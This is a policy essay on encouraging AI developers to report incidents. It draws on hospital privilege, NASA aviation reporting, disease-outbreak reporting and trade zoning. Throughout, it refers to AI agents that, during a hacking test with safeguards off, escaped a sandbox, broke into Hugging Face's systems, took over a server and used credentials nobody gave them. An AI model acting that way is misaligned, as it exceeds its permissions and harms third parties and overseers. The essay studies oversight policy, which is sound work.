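The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 created the most developed evidence privilege in American health care. It also set up patient safety organisations, which collect accounts of errors from many hospitals and look for patterns. The privilege covers information that a hospital gathers in order to report to one of these organisations and then does report. Plaintiffs can't obtain this information or use it in court, state licensing boards can't use it to discipline the hospital, and journalists can't get it through a public-records request. In a criminal case, a judge can release it after reviewing it privately, but only if it contains material evidence of a crime and that evidence isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

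The Act protects the hospital's account of an error but not the underlying facts. If a nurse gives a patient ten times the right dose, the patient can still sue, obtain the medical record and question the nurse under oath, but the hospital can withhold its analysis of why the drug's label was easy to misread. Original records, such as charts and bills, never become privileged, even if the hospital sends copies to a safety organisation.

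Hospitals and patients have fought over what the privilege covers. Kentucky's highest court ruled in 2014 that it didn't cover a report that state rules required the hospital to make. In 2017, Florida's highest court reached a similar result, relying partly on a state constitutional right of patients to see records of medical mistakes. The federal health department had warned in 2016 that hospitals couldn't use the privileged system to meet or avoid their other reporting duties. So hospitals were unsure for more than a decade about what they could keep private, even under a federal statute that expressly overrides state law.

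In AI, the equivalent of the medical record would be the agent's logs, the prompts, the monitoring alerts and the messages staff sent at the time, and the equivalent of the hospital's analysis would be the engineers' later explanation of what went wrong. Unlike a hospital, which has to keep medical records, a developer largely decides which logs to keep. If it deletes them, the facts are no longer "discoverable elsewhere", and the privilege covers the only good account of the event. An evidence privilege would therefore be hard to defend without the data-preservation rules that GovAI wants.

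### Why pilots write to NASA

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed it. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots didn't get the warning.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a programme for reporting such near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, to receive the reports. A NASA analyst can phone the pilot with questions. The analyst then removes the name and other identifying details before the report goes into a database. NASA sends the pilot a dated slip as proof of filing.

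If the FAA later finds out about the mistake by another route, it can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension on these conditions:

- the pilot filed within 10 days of the event or of learning about it
- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident and didn't show that the pilot was unfit to fly
- the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation during the previous five years

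NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names still attached.

Under similar rules, the Hugging Face break-in would probably have counted as an accident, so OpenAI would have had no protection for it. The earlier warnings would have been near misses. To be protected, a report about the June 27 monitoring alert would have had to be filed by July 7, four days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Protection would have removed the fear of a fine as a reason not to file, but OpenAI might still not have filed, since its on-call staff had advised that the test could continue.

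Removing names would hide an AI developer less well than it hides a pilot. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but a reader who knows that one of six companies let its agents take over a server can probably guess which one. Aviation's use of an independent recipient is easier to copy. NIST, one of the three recipients under the federal guidance, has no power to fine a developer. But a developer would need a clear rule about who else in government could see its report.

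### Do protected people report more?

NASA's aviation reporting programme has received more than two million reports since the mid-1970s, according to Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They reviewed reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, pesticides, rail and health care. They describe the NASA programme as the gold standard for voluntary reporting and credit it with finding hazards that no other source had revealed. This is good evidence that pilots use the programme, but it doesn't show that the waiver alone is the reason. The FAA also involved the industry early in the design, and pilots can see why it is useful to warn other pilots about a confusing runway.

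A change in Danish law comes closer to a test. In 2001, Denmark gave pilots and air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment if they reported an incident within 72 hours, except for accidents, sabotage and negligence caused by drugs or alcohol. Reports to Danish air traffic control then rose from about 15 one year to more than 900 the next, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) by the Global Aviation Information Network, a group of airlines, regulators and other aviation bodies. Reports of aircraft flying too close together rose much less, from about 15 to between 40 and 50. Most of the new reports therefore concerned smaller events, as one would hope from a system meant to catch problems early.

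But the Danish law also made it an offence not to report. The jump in reports followed both protection and a duty to report, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

The hospital evidence is weaker. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery. Doctors have an interest in gaining that protection, and their answer did not commit them to reporting more. By 2018, when federal inspectors surveyed them, more than half of general hospitals had joined a patient safety organisation under the 2005 Act, but another federal law had also encouraged larger hospitals to join.

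The railways copied the aviation system, with NASA again receiving the reports, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined. Some later left because they thought the system was ineffective. Railroad companies range from short local lines to national operators, so the number that joined doesn't show what share of workers had access. A railway worker can use the system only if their employer has joined, whereas any pilot can report to NASA without asking an airline. A safe harbor for AI developers would depend on the company's decision in the same way as the railway system.

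Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other programmes, but the AI industry has almost none. The FAA's close relationship with the airlines also helped those programmes work, but a similar relationship with AI companies might look like regulatory capture.

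None of this is strong evidence that protected reports are more candid. To test that, a researcher would have to compare reports with an independent record of what happened, and most aviation near misses have no such record. NASA warns that its report counts don't measure how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to file. Candor could be easier to test at AI developers, where an auditor could check a report against the logs.

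### California keeps the report private but not harmless

SB 53 gives developers one of the four protections. It exempts critical safety incident reports from California's public-records law, so a journalist or a rival can't get a copy by requesting one under that law. Officials who pass a report to another part of government must consider trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

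SB 53 does not waive penalties for the underlying event, keep the report out of evidence or stop an injured person from suing. It lists the attorney general, the state's chief civil enforcer, among those who may pass reports on, which implies that the attorney general can read them. Illinois will send ordinary incident reports directly to its attorney general. Developers therefore have little reason under either law to feel safer about writing a fuller report.

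Sending reports to an enforcer can be useful. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut identity-theft complaints by 10.1% on average. Companies probably took more care because an enforcer would hear about their failures, and full legal protection could remove that pressure.

Wei and Heim found that few systems are meant both to learn from incidents and to hold companies responsible for them, because the two aims call for opposite designs. They suggest a separate system for each. California could, for example, keep its mandatory report open to enforcers and add a protected channel that sends near-miss reports to a different recipient.

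Developers and think tanks can't create most of these protections without a government. The voluntary SAFE framework, drafted after the Hugging Face incident, binds only those who agree to it, so it can't keep a report out of court or stop a victim from suing.

### The White House changes its approach

In October 2026, the White House's AI task force warned developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Eastland (2026) reported that month in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the administration was also relying on legal liability to enforce AI safety.

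Eastland (2026) reports in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* that by November 12, officials at a White House meeting had recommended that agencies ease their approach to liability for cybersecurity incidents so that AI companies would report serious ones. An official who spoke anonymously about the closed meeting said the task force wanted agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months or longer. The argument was that the old standards for taking action over a cyber incident may be out of date and discourage companies from sharing important information.

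The administration's public account is compatible with the anonymous one but does not extend the leniency to AI developers. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story, says the task force discussed how critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, could report attacks "without fear of legal consequences". It describes national reporting standards for AI developers as a separate topic. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reports that the group discussed options and adopted no new legal protection.

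The recommended 12 months could mean that an agency would never penalise anything a developer reports during that year, or that it would suspend enforcement for a year and then resume it. Most federal civil penalties have a five-year time limit, so under the second reading, a developer that promptly reported an incident in the eleventh month could remain open to a penalty for nearly five years after enforcement resumed. A developer's lawyers would probably advise it to wait for firmer protection before reporting.

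Even the generous reading covers only regulatory liability. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman, Andrew Ferguson, attended the meeting, could decide not to seek penalties. But it can't promise how a court will rule in a lawsuit someone else brings.

### Whom would a federal promise bind?

A recommendation from a White House task force doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. California is suing OpenAI under state law, which doesn't change when a federal agency chooses not to enforce federal law. A promise of federal non-enforcement wouldn't reliably bind a later administration either.

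Congress can shield safety data from use in state courts as well as federal ones. In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld a federal law that keeps road-safety data from being used in lawsuits. A man whose wife had died at a dangerous junction in Washington state wanted the county's accident records, some of which the county had assembled to apply for federal money to make the junction safer. The court reasoned that Congress could expect local governments to collect better data if nobody could use the data against them. But the law didn't protect records that the sheriff had made for other purposes, so the family could still seek those.

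A 2022 federal law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies uses much the same design. Nobody can use a company's report, or drafts written solely to prepare it, as evidence in a federal or state court. Documents the company created for any other reason get no protection. Congress could apply this wording to AI incidents with few changes.

The older law on voluntary sharing, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, is less suitable. It protects companies from liability when they exchange technical signs of an attack with one another or the government, and it is due to expire on December 11, 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, warns that without it "the lawyers get a veto over the threat feeds". Renewal would help a developer share the internet addresses its agents used or the software flaw they exploited. But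 the law wouldn't protect the most useful parts of an AI incident report, such as an admission that staff saw an alert and let the test continue.

### What protection could cost victims and the public

Legal protection could let a developer that ran a dangerous test with weak safeguards escape the consequences by filing a prompt report. This objection is strongest against immunity from fines and private lawsuits. A rule that only bars the report from being used as evidence is milder, because the developer stays responsible for what it did and the people it harmed can still win in court if they prove their case from other material.

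Hospital patients know which hospital treated them and can ask for their records. A company whose systems an AI agent entered may not know about the intrusion, and if it does, it may not know whose agent it was. Hugging Face was in that position for several days, even though it had its own security team, and a small business would do worse. A fair privilege for incident reports would therefore require the developer to tell victims promptly what the agent did to them and to preserve the relevant logs. Neither the notice nor the logs should be privileged.

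The public could also lose information it gets now. Five of the main allegations in California's complaint rest on documents that OpenAI published. If the law protected reports to a regulator but not public ones, a cautious developer would put the candid account in the protected filing and publish only a brief statement. Outside researchers would then learn less than they did from OpenAI's August report. To qualify for protection, developers could be required to publish a summary detailed enough for other developers to look for the same fault. The bar on using the filing as evidence would also cover the summary.

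A developer that hears a journalist is about to publish could file a report the night before and claim credit for candour. The law could refuse protection once a victim, a journalist or an investigator has raised the incident. Applied strictly, though, that rule would have given OpenAI no protection for disclosing the warnings of May and June, because Hugging Face had already gone public by the time OpenAI identified itself. It would be better to decide protection fact by fact. A developer that reports after exposure would get no credit for what outsiders already knew, but the evidence bar would cover anything new it added.

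A company might also send every embarrassing document to the protected channel and then refuse to produce any of them. The Patient Safety Act and the 2022 cyber law both address this by leaving original records unprotected. Documents with two purposes are harder to handle, such as an engineer's memo that explains a failure to regulators and tells colleagues how to fix it. Under the "solely to prepare it" test, plaintiffs could obtain that memo. Companies would respond by writing a separate document for each purpose, and perhaps by writing less down. Wei and Heim note that firms afraid of litigation may already deliberately keep less documentation.

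### How firm do the limits need to be?

Most safe harbors exclude reckless conduct, and one for AI should too. But a looser definition of recklessness makes the protection less valuable. Suppose a developer's lawyers see a 30% chance that a court will later call its conduct reckless. In the earlier example, the safe harbor would then remove an average of only $84 million of the legal cost, instead of the whole $120 million. The concealment penalty needed to make reporting worthwhile would rise from just over $100 million to just over $280 million.

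It can be uncertain whether a decision was reckless. OpenAI resumed testing on July 7, after repairing the server that its agents had taken over. A prosecutor could call that reckless. OpenAI could answer that it had fixed the flaw it knew about and that its leaders hadn't understood the other signs. Neither argument is absurd, and a developer that had to predict the outcome before filing a report might decide not to file.

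To lift the protection, the state must show that the developer was reckless, but the best proof may be in the report it isn't allowed to use. The Patient Safety Act's procedure for crimes would work here. A judge would read the report privately and decide whether the exception applies. It would also help to set clear conditions that an auditor can check without judging anyone's state of mind, such as whether the developer reported within 72 hours, kept its logs or had switched off a required monitor.

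Governments could ask for more than a report in return for the larger protections. ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes immunity from liability as an incentive that a government offers in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. Those conditions seem reasonable for a limit on private lawsuits, which takes something from people who never agreed to the exchange. They would be excessive for a rule that keeps near-miss reports from being used as evidence, because developers would have to submit to an audit before they could tell anyone about a small problem.

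### Near misses first

Legal protection for reports has the fewest drawbacks when nobody was hurt, because no victim loses evidence and there is little to punish with a fine. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Wei and Heim found a consensus among researchers that people who report their own near misses should not face punishment.

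A law can require reports and also protect those who make them. An estimated 90% of reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's main database of drug and device problems come from manufacturers that are legally required to report. Since the agent escapes, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, has argued that voluntary reports from AI companies have proved insufficient and that reporting should be mandatory. The Danish law combined a duty to report with protection, as do GovAI's recommendations, which include mandatory reports of near misses and a pilot of safe harbors for candid, early reporting.

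A pilot program could supply some of the evidence that aviation and medicine lack. A regulator could protect one type of near miss in the first year, such as agents reaching the internet from a sandbox, and add a second type in the next, such as agents using credentials that nobody gave them. The comparison would be between types of event because there are too few frontier developers to learn much from comparing protected companies with unprotected ones. Outside auditors would sample the logs in both years and check how many qualifying events each developer had reported, how quickly, and how much it had left out. The auditors would have to classify the events themselves, because a developer could otherwise report the use of a stolen credential as an internet escape to get protection a year early.

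## Can a developer that reports be shielded from customers, investors and rivals?

Legal protection won't stop customers from moving to another supplier after reading about an incident. That loss is part of M, the market cost in the reporting inequality, and regulators can't waive it because they don't impose it. Countries that report an outbreak have the same problem, because other countries may stop buying their food or admitting their travellers. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its neighbours immediately banned Peruvian food. Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health and productivity (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007, *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*).

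### When does a country report?

Malani and Laxminarayan model the decision as a game with three players. A country finds signs of an outbreak and decides whether to report them. If it does, WHO sends medical help, which makes a full epidemic less likely, and trading partners impose sanctions, meaning any cut in trade or travel. In the simplest version, the country reports if

S − R ≤ (e₀ − e₁) × Y

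S is the country's loss from sanctions after a report. R is its loss from sanctions that partners impose without a report because they suspect an outbreak. The chance of an epidemic is e₀ without WHO's help and e₁ with it, and Y is the country's own loss if an epidemic occurs.

In this invented example, an epidemic would cost the country $10 billion. Help would cut the chance of an epidemic from 30% to 10%, so it is worth $2 billion. Figures in the table are in billions of dollars.

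| Situation | Sanctions after a report | Sanctions without one | Extra cost of reporting | Value of help | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners react only to reports | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | Hide |
| Partners already restrict trade out of suspicion | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | Report |
| A better test makes partners less suspicious | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | Hide |
| Same test, but help rules out an epidemic | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | Report |

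Sanctions based on suspicion encourage reporting, because a country that is already losing trade has less to gain by hiding an outbreak. Such losses occurred in France in 2006, when people ate 20% less poultry before anyone had found avian influenza there.

In the model, better detection can discourage reporting, though it does not always. If a test misses fewer outbreaks, trading partners find a country's silence more reassuring and relax their restrictions, so the country has more to lose by reporting. If a test gives fewer false alarms, partners take a positive result more seriously and may respond more harshly. The published version, *Incentives for reporting infectious disease outbreaks* (2011), keeps this finding and adds that informal sources of information about outbreaks are less likely to discourage disclosure.

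The 2007 draft also suggests that if WHO audits could credibly show how risky each country was, the safest countries would volunteer for one so that partners would relax restrictions on them. The remaining countries would then look worse than average, so the safest of those would volunteer too, and under some conditions only the riskiest would stay out.

Malani and Laxminarayan see the same problem in companies that find defects in their products. The government can offer a company help, but the company's customers are too scattered to coordinate with the government and can only stop buying.

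Help is probably worth little to a frontier developer, because most of the harm from an incident falls on others and the developer usually understands its model better than any agency does. Raising R, the penalty for staying silent, would be easier. A bank choosing an AI supplier could ask how many tests the developer had run, how many incidents it had found and who had checked the count. If the bank treated an unaudited count of zero as a warning sign, the developer could no longer protect the sale by hiding incidents.

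### What meningitis reports show

Meningitis reporting in Africa is a partial test of these ideas. After an outbreak linked to the 1987 Hajj, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to have a vaccine that cost $55, more than many could afford. African governments may have feared that reporting an outbreak would draw attention to their pilgrims. From 1996, an international group supplied subsidised vaccine to countries whose reported cases passed an epidemic threshold.

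Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, analysed reports from 54 African countries before and after each change. Under the Saudi rule, the share of countries reporting any meningitis fell by about five percentage points a year, compared with the earlier trend. After countries began receiving vaccine in return for reporting, the share rose by about six points a year. Measles reports, which neither policy should have affected, showed no significant change.

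The evidence on vaccine supply is stronger than that on the Saudi rule. When the researchers used measles as a control, the fall in reporting linked to the Saudi rule shrank to about three points a year and was only weakly significant, while the rise linked to vaccine supply held up. WHO introduced a standard method for reporting meningitis at the same time as the vaccine supply, which probably accounts for some of the rise. But the method should have helped most in the countries with the most meningitis, and reporting rose more in countries with less. The researchers caution that a study like this can't prove cause.

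The AI equivalent of the vaccine would be something a developer needs and can get only by reporting. It might be a tested fix from another developer that has seen the same behaviour.

### Omicron

Sanctions can follow a report quickly, as they did after South Africa announced a new COVID-19 variant, later named Omicron, on November 25, 2021. Some governments restricted travel less than a day after local authorities had confirmed the variant, according to BusinessLIVE's *SA wants countries to reconsider travel bans over Omicron variant* (2021). South Africa's foreign ministry called this "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing".

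Health Policy Watch's *Omicron Travel Bans Violate International Health Rules* reported that within a week, 56 countries had restricted travel and more than 600 South African tourism businesses had lost over $63 million in cancelled bookings. The booking figure comes from a quick survey by tourism associations that wanted the bans lifted, but even a much smaller loss would have hurt an industry that had just begun to recover.

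The travel bans followed South Africa's report more closely than the spread of Omicron. The Netherlands found the variant in samples that predated South Africa's announcement but faced no travel bans, according to the South African news site Daily Maverick. Several southern African countries faced bans despite having no detected cases. In the model, the bans on these neighbours were sanctions based on suspicion. They left the neighbours with less to lose by reporting cases of their own, but did nothing for South Africa, which had already reported.

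The governments that imposed travel bans had a reason, since bans may delay a new disease by a few weeks, as Daily Maverick notes, and that time can be useful to a health service. But Britain, the first to impose a ban, lifted it on December 15, when Omicron was already the dominant strain there, according to the medical article *Omicron*. In January 2022, WHO's emergency committee advised countries to lift or ease their bans. It also warned that such measures may "discourage transparent and rapid reporting" of new variants, according to *Blanket Travel Restrictions Don't Work*, from UNWTO, the UN's tourism agency.

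African Arguments' *Rich countries can't feign shock if the next variant goes undetected* quotes a critic who thought South Africa should have found out more about the variant before telling the world. The model predicts this attitude, but the quote isn't evidence that any government has since hidden a variant. South Africa reported even though it had good reason to expect restrictions.

### A rule against overreaction

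WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* are meant to limit such reactions. Under Article 43, a country may go further than WHO recommends, but only if no reasonably available measure would give the protection it needs while restricting traffic less. It must base its measures on scientific principles and the available evidence and advice. If it turns travellers or goods away, or delays them for more than 24 hours, it must generally tell WHO within 48 hours and explain the health reason. It must also review the measures within three months.

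WHO can then ask the country to reconsider, but it can't order a change. A country harmed by such measures can ask the country imposing them for consultations. An amendment in force since September 2025 lets WHO's director-general facilitate those talks, but the United States has rejected the amendment.

Not all countries follow WHO's travel advice during outbreaks. In *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, Rhymer and Speare (2016) examined the rules that 187 countries applied to travellers from west Africa. More than two-thirds stayed within WHO's advice, but 58 countries (31%) exceeded or disregarded it. Of these, 43, including Australia and Canada, barred foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola. Going further than WHO advises doesn't automatically break Article 43 of the International Health Regulations, so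 some of the 58 may not have broken it. Rhymer and Speare saw the lack of clear consequences for ignoring the advice as a weakness of the regulations.

During the Omicron bans, Botswana's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Athaliah Molokomme, said the countries restricting travel had not followed the Article 43 process.

A similar rule for AI could bind government agencies, which are both regulators and large customers. An agency that suspended a developer's products after a report would have to give its reasons within 48 hours, choose the narrowest restriction that dealt with the risk, and review it within three months. The government couldn't reasonably apply this to private customers, who are free to change suppliers for any reason. But a developer and a large customer could agree in their contract which kinds of incident would let the customer suspend which services.

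### Zones and compartments

A more practical way to limit the loss in animal health is to agree on what a restriction will cover. A zone is a geographical area with its own disease status, so an outbreak in one province need not stop exports from the rest of the country. A compartment is a group of animals kept separate from others by how their farms are run. One company's chicken farms, hatchery and slaughterhouse could form a compartment if they shared strict biosecurity, even if the sites were far apart. WOAH's *Terrestrial Animal Health Code* says compartments may allow trade to continue after an outbreak.

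Spain provides a recent test of zoning. It found African swine fever near Barcelona on November 28, 2025, and halted all pork shipments to China the same day. Three days later, China confirmed that it would accept pork from the rest of Spain, under a protocol the two countries had signed earlier that year, according to The Pig Site's *China clears Spain's pork exports despite ASF outbreak* (2025). EU countries also kept buying, except from companies within 20 kilometres of the outbreak.

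Spain exported €8.783 billion of pork products in 2024, according to the pig-industry website 333 (2025). EU countries bought €5.096 billion of that and China €1.097 billion. So the buyers of about 70% of Spain's pork exports by value restricted imports from only a small part of the country.

Spain's losses were much greater in some other markets. A Spanish meat industry association, quoted by the Catalan newspaper Ara, said exports to Mexico had fallen to zero. The Philippines, previously one of the top three destinations for Spanish pork, bought none in the first quarter of 2026, then reopened its market on a regional basis in May. But South Korea, which had a regional agreement with Spain, bought 53.1% more than a year earlier, according to PigUA.info's *Spanish pork exports to third countries fell by 14% in Q1 2026*.

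Spain's total pork exports outside the EU fell 14%, from 392,091 tonnes to 337,059, according to 333's *Spanish pork exports to third countries fall in Q1 2026* (2026). Not all of the drop was due to swine fever. China bought much less even though most of Spain could still export there, and S&P Global lists Chinese anti-dumping duties among the industry's other problems that year.

China treated Brazil more harshly than Spain. It banned all Brazilian chicken in May 2025 after avian influenza reached one commercial farm, and lifted the ban only on November 7, according to Peduzzi (2025). That was 142 days after Brazil declared itself free of the disease on June 18. Different diseases and trade politics may explain some of the contrast, but Spain clearly benefited from having its protocol in place before it needed one.

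### Drawing the boundary around an AI incident

For AI, the closest equivalent to a zone is a particular model or use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a hacking test with some safeguards switched off. A proportionate restriction would have stopped similar tests and limited what the same models could do unsupervised online. It could have left a customer using one of the company's older models to summarise invoices unaffected.

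The closest equivalent to a compartment is a service that the developer runs separately, such as one for hospitals, with its own servers, credentials and monitoring. An agent that escaped from a test environment would have no route into that service. An outside auditor would have to certify the separation before any incident, since few customers would believe a developer that first described it on the day of one.

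But separate servers don't help if the fault is in the model itself. Animals on two well-fenced farms can still get sick if their feed comes from the same contaminated mill, and two services can have the same fault if their models came from the same training run. A developer would need a record of which products share which models and training methods, and the auditor would have to check that record too. If the cause is still unknown, the boundary should start wide and shrink as evidence comes in, even though the developer will prefer to start with a narrow one.

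### Who needs to know, and when?

Another way to reduce M is to control when the public hears about an incident and whether it learns the developer's name. California partly does this by exempting reports from public-records requests, but the exemption doesn't say when the state should publish anything. A regulator could keep a report confidential for 90 days while the developer fixed the fault, and then publish it. Customers would then learn about the fault and the fix together.

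Partial protection can be enough. In the earlier invented example, a developer with full legal immunity still faced a market cost of $80 million for reporting, against an expected cost of $60.2 million for hiding the incident. Cutting the market cost by a quarter, to $60 million, would make reporting cheaper than hiding.

If a developer is shielded, people who could have protected themselves may not know they need to. Health authorities in southern China told Beijing about a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases in November 2002, but China didn't report the outbreak, later named SARS, to WHO until the following February. By May, 7,000 people in 30 countries had caught it. The delay didn't protect China's tourism industry either. Chinese hotels lost 80% of their guests during the outbreak, according to *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*.

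A confidential report should never delay a warning to victims or customers, who can act on it without the developer's full analysis. Some of them will make the warning public, as Hugging Face did with its own discovery, and the developer should not be able to stop them.

Near misses are easier to keep confidential because nobody outside the company has to act on them. A regulator could publish a quarterly total for all developers, such as the number of times agents had used credentials that nobody gave them. Customers would learn how common the problem was but not which developers had reported it.

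Such a pool could break up, as the group of unaudited countries does in Malani and Laxminarayan's model. A developer with no near misses would want to say so, the developer with the next fewest would then want to publish its figure, and customers would soon suspect those that stayed silent. Developers could agree not to advertise their own figures, but an agreement among competitors to withhold safety information would raise antitrust questions and leave customers worse off. A simpler answer is to limit pooled totals to the first year or two of a new reporting rule, while developers are still learning to count near misses in the same way.

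Joint disclosure spreads attention across several developers without hiding their names. After one developer discovered a new kind of failure, the others would search their own logs for it, and all would publish their results on the same day in the same format. If OpenAI and Anthropic had published their incidents together, instead of in July and October, readers could have more easily judged OpenAI's complaint that California had singled it out. The publication date would have to be firm, or the slowest company would delay the others.

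### What developers already tell one another

Frontier developers already have a private channel for some of this information. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats from people trying to access or manipulate those models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part in the first phase. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for example to improve their monitoring or test their own models for the same flaw.

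The restriction on use directly addresses the fear of helping rivals, but it is hard to enforce once a competitor's engineers have learned something. The Forum says that the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies but doesn't describe any. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, said the details of how the agreement was being implemented were unclear. It also found no public evidence that xAI, which is not one of those six companies, systematically shared such information with the industry.

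The categories fit some AI incidents better than others. A flaw that lets an agent out of its sandbox is clearly a vulnerability, but a developer might not have to share that its staff saw warning signs and let a test continue, even though other developers could learn just as much from that.

The Forum argues that sharing information should not trigger a duty to report to the government, because companies would share less if it did. That is reasonable if it means that sending a message to the Forum doesn't set a deadline for reporting to the government. But the incident described in the message should still set one if the law covers it. Otherwise, a developer could tell five competitors about an incident without telling the regulator or the victims.

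### How much does disclosure cost in the market?

There is little evidence on M for AI developers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares when it disclosed its incidents, so investors' reactions can't be measured from a stock price. Customers' decisions are mostly private. Even a measured loss would be hard to interpret, because some customers would have left over the incident itself, however they learned of it.

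There are signs of competitive pressure. In September, while OpenAI limited the release of its Astra model and spoke soberly about safety, Anthropic told customers that its new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Customers frustrated by OpenAI's caution therefore had an alternative. The article describes how the two companies presented themselves, but does not report how many customers switched.

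Investors have reason to worry about government action as well as lost sales. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) treats the government's ability to shut Anthropic down as a difficulty for its planned sale of shares. If disclosure makes a shutdown order more likely, part of M depends on how regulators respond, and a rule that kept restrictions narrow would reduce that part.

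Anthropic's share filing of October 2026 can't show whether a developer that reports incidents can be shielded from customers, investors and rivals. The risk section of such a filing lists what could go wrong, so a warning there that incidents might drive customers away would be a forecast, not a record of losses. The section matters more for what it requires of the company. The newsletter The State of AI points out that it is a legal statement to people deciding whether to buy the stock, and that the company is liable for it.

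Securities law limits how much a confidential report can protect a developer. A developer selling shares must disclose a serious incident in its prospectus if leaving it out would mislead investors, even if it has already told a safety regulator in private. Near misses will seldom be important enough to require this. For a serious incident, a 90-day delay in disclosure might be impossible, even if a regulator had promised one.

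Openness may also win customers. The State of AI argues that Anthropic's willingness to talk about the dangers of AI has set it apart commercially. But warning that AI in general is dangerous is much less damaging to a company than admitting that its own model sent the police a false tip. The officials in Ernst's survey who valued a reputation for transparency also had trading partners who would deal with them again for decades, whereas AI customers can switch suppliers quickly.

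Confidentiality should be optional for a developer that reports an incident, and it should end on a fixed date. A developer that expects to gain from openness should be free to publish its report on the first day, without waiting for competitors that would rather say nothing.

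## Who can report when the company does not?

A developer controls when and how an incident becomes public only while nobody else reports it. Farmers have less control, because vets and laboratories must also report notifiable diseases, and anyone can phone the authorities about a neighbour's sick animals. Each extra person who might report raises p, the term in the reporting inequality for the chance that a hidden event becomes known anyway.

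A small rise in p, the chance that a hidden incident is exposed, can be enough to make reporting worthwhile if the developer also has legal protection. In the earlier invented example, p was 20%. If one more group of people has an independent 10% chance of exposing the incident, p rises to 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. With full legal immunity, reporting becomes worthwhile for the developer when p is about 27%. Without immunity, p must be about 67%, which would take nine such groups.

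### Vets, laboratories and neighbours

In the United States, a federally accredited vet must immediately report any suspected animal disease that isn't known to exist in the country. In England, doctors must report a notifiable disease as soon as they suspect it, and a laboratory that identifies the organism must report separately. Neither report requires the patient's consent.

A vet who reports may lose the farmer as a client. Laboratories usually deal less directly with the farmer, and they can send reports automatically. *Statewide System of Electronic Notifiable Disease Reporting From Clinical Laboratories* (Effler et al., 1999) compared automatic reports with conventional ones in Hawaii. Of 357 reported illnesses, 201 reached the health department only through the automatic system and 32 only through the conventional one. The automatic reports also arrived 3.8 days earlier on average.

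Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic came to light after an official vet at a slaughterhouse in Essex noticed blisters on pigs on February 19. Officials checked the farms that supplied the slaughterhouse and found an infected pig farm in Northumberland, hundreds of miles away, whose owner had not reported the disease. By then the virus had already spread through livestock markets. Someone other than the owner can uncover a hidden outbreak, but often later than the owner could have reported it.

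Members of the public find pests too. Residents discovered the Asian longhorned beetle, which kills hardwood trees, in Brooklyn in 1996, Chicago in 1998 and Worcester, Massachusetts, in 2008. The beetles had been in Worcester for years before residents found them.

### Going around a government

Under Article 9 of the International Health Regulations, WHO can ask a government to verify unofficial reports, such as those from doctors, journalists and foreign laboratories. WHO may keep a source confidential only where this is "duly justified", so the government will normally learn where the report came from, and a doctor who contacts WHO about an outbreak in their own country can't count on anonymity.

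The same article requires a government to tell WHO, within 24 hours as far as practicable, when it finds evidence of a health risk in another country that could spread internationally. The evidence could be an infected traveller or contaminated goods. A similar rule for AI would require a company to tell a regulator when another company's agent breaks into its systems.

WHO relied on unofficial information at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On December 31, 2019, it picked up a notice on the Wuhan health commission's website and an alert on ProMED, a service that circulates news of outbreaks. It asked China for information the next day and received a reply on January 3.

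Also on January 3, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a hospital eye doctor. Four days earlier, he had told former classmates in a private group chat that seven people linked to a seafood market had SARS. He soon corrected himself, writing that it was a coronavirus and the exact strain was not yet known. Screenshots spread online. The police made him sign a statement that his message was untrue and had disturbed social order. He went back to work, caught the virus and died on February 7. In March, after a national investigation, the police withdrew the reprimand and apologised to his family.

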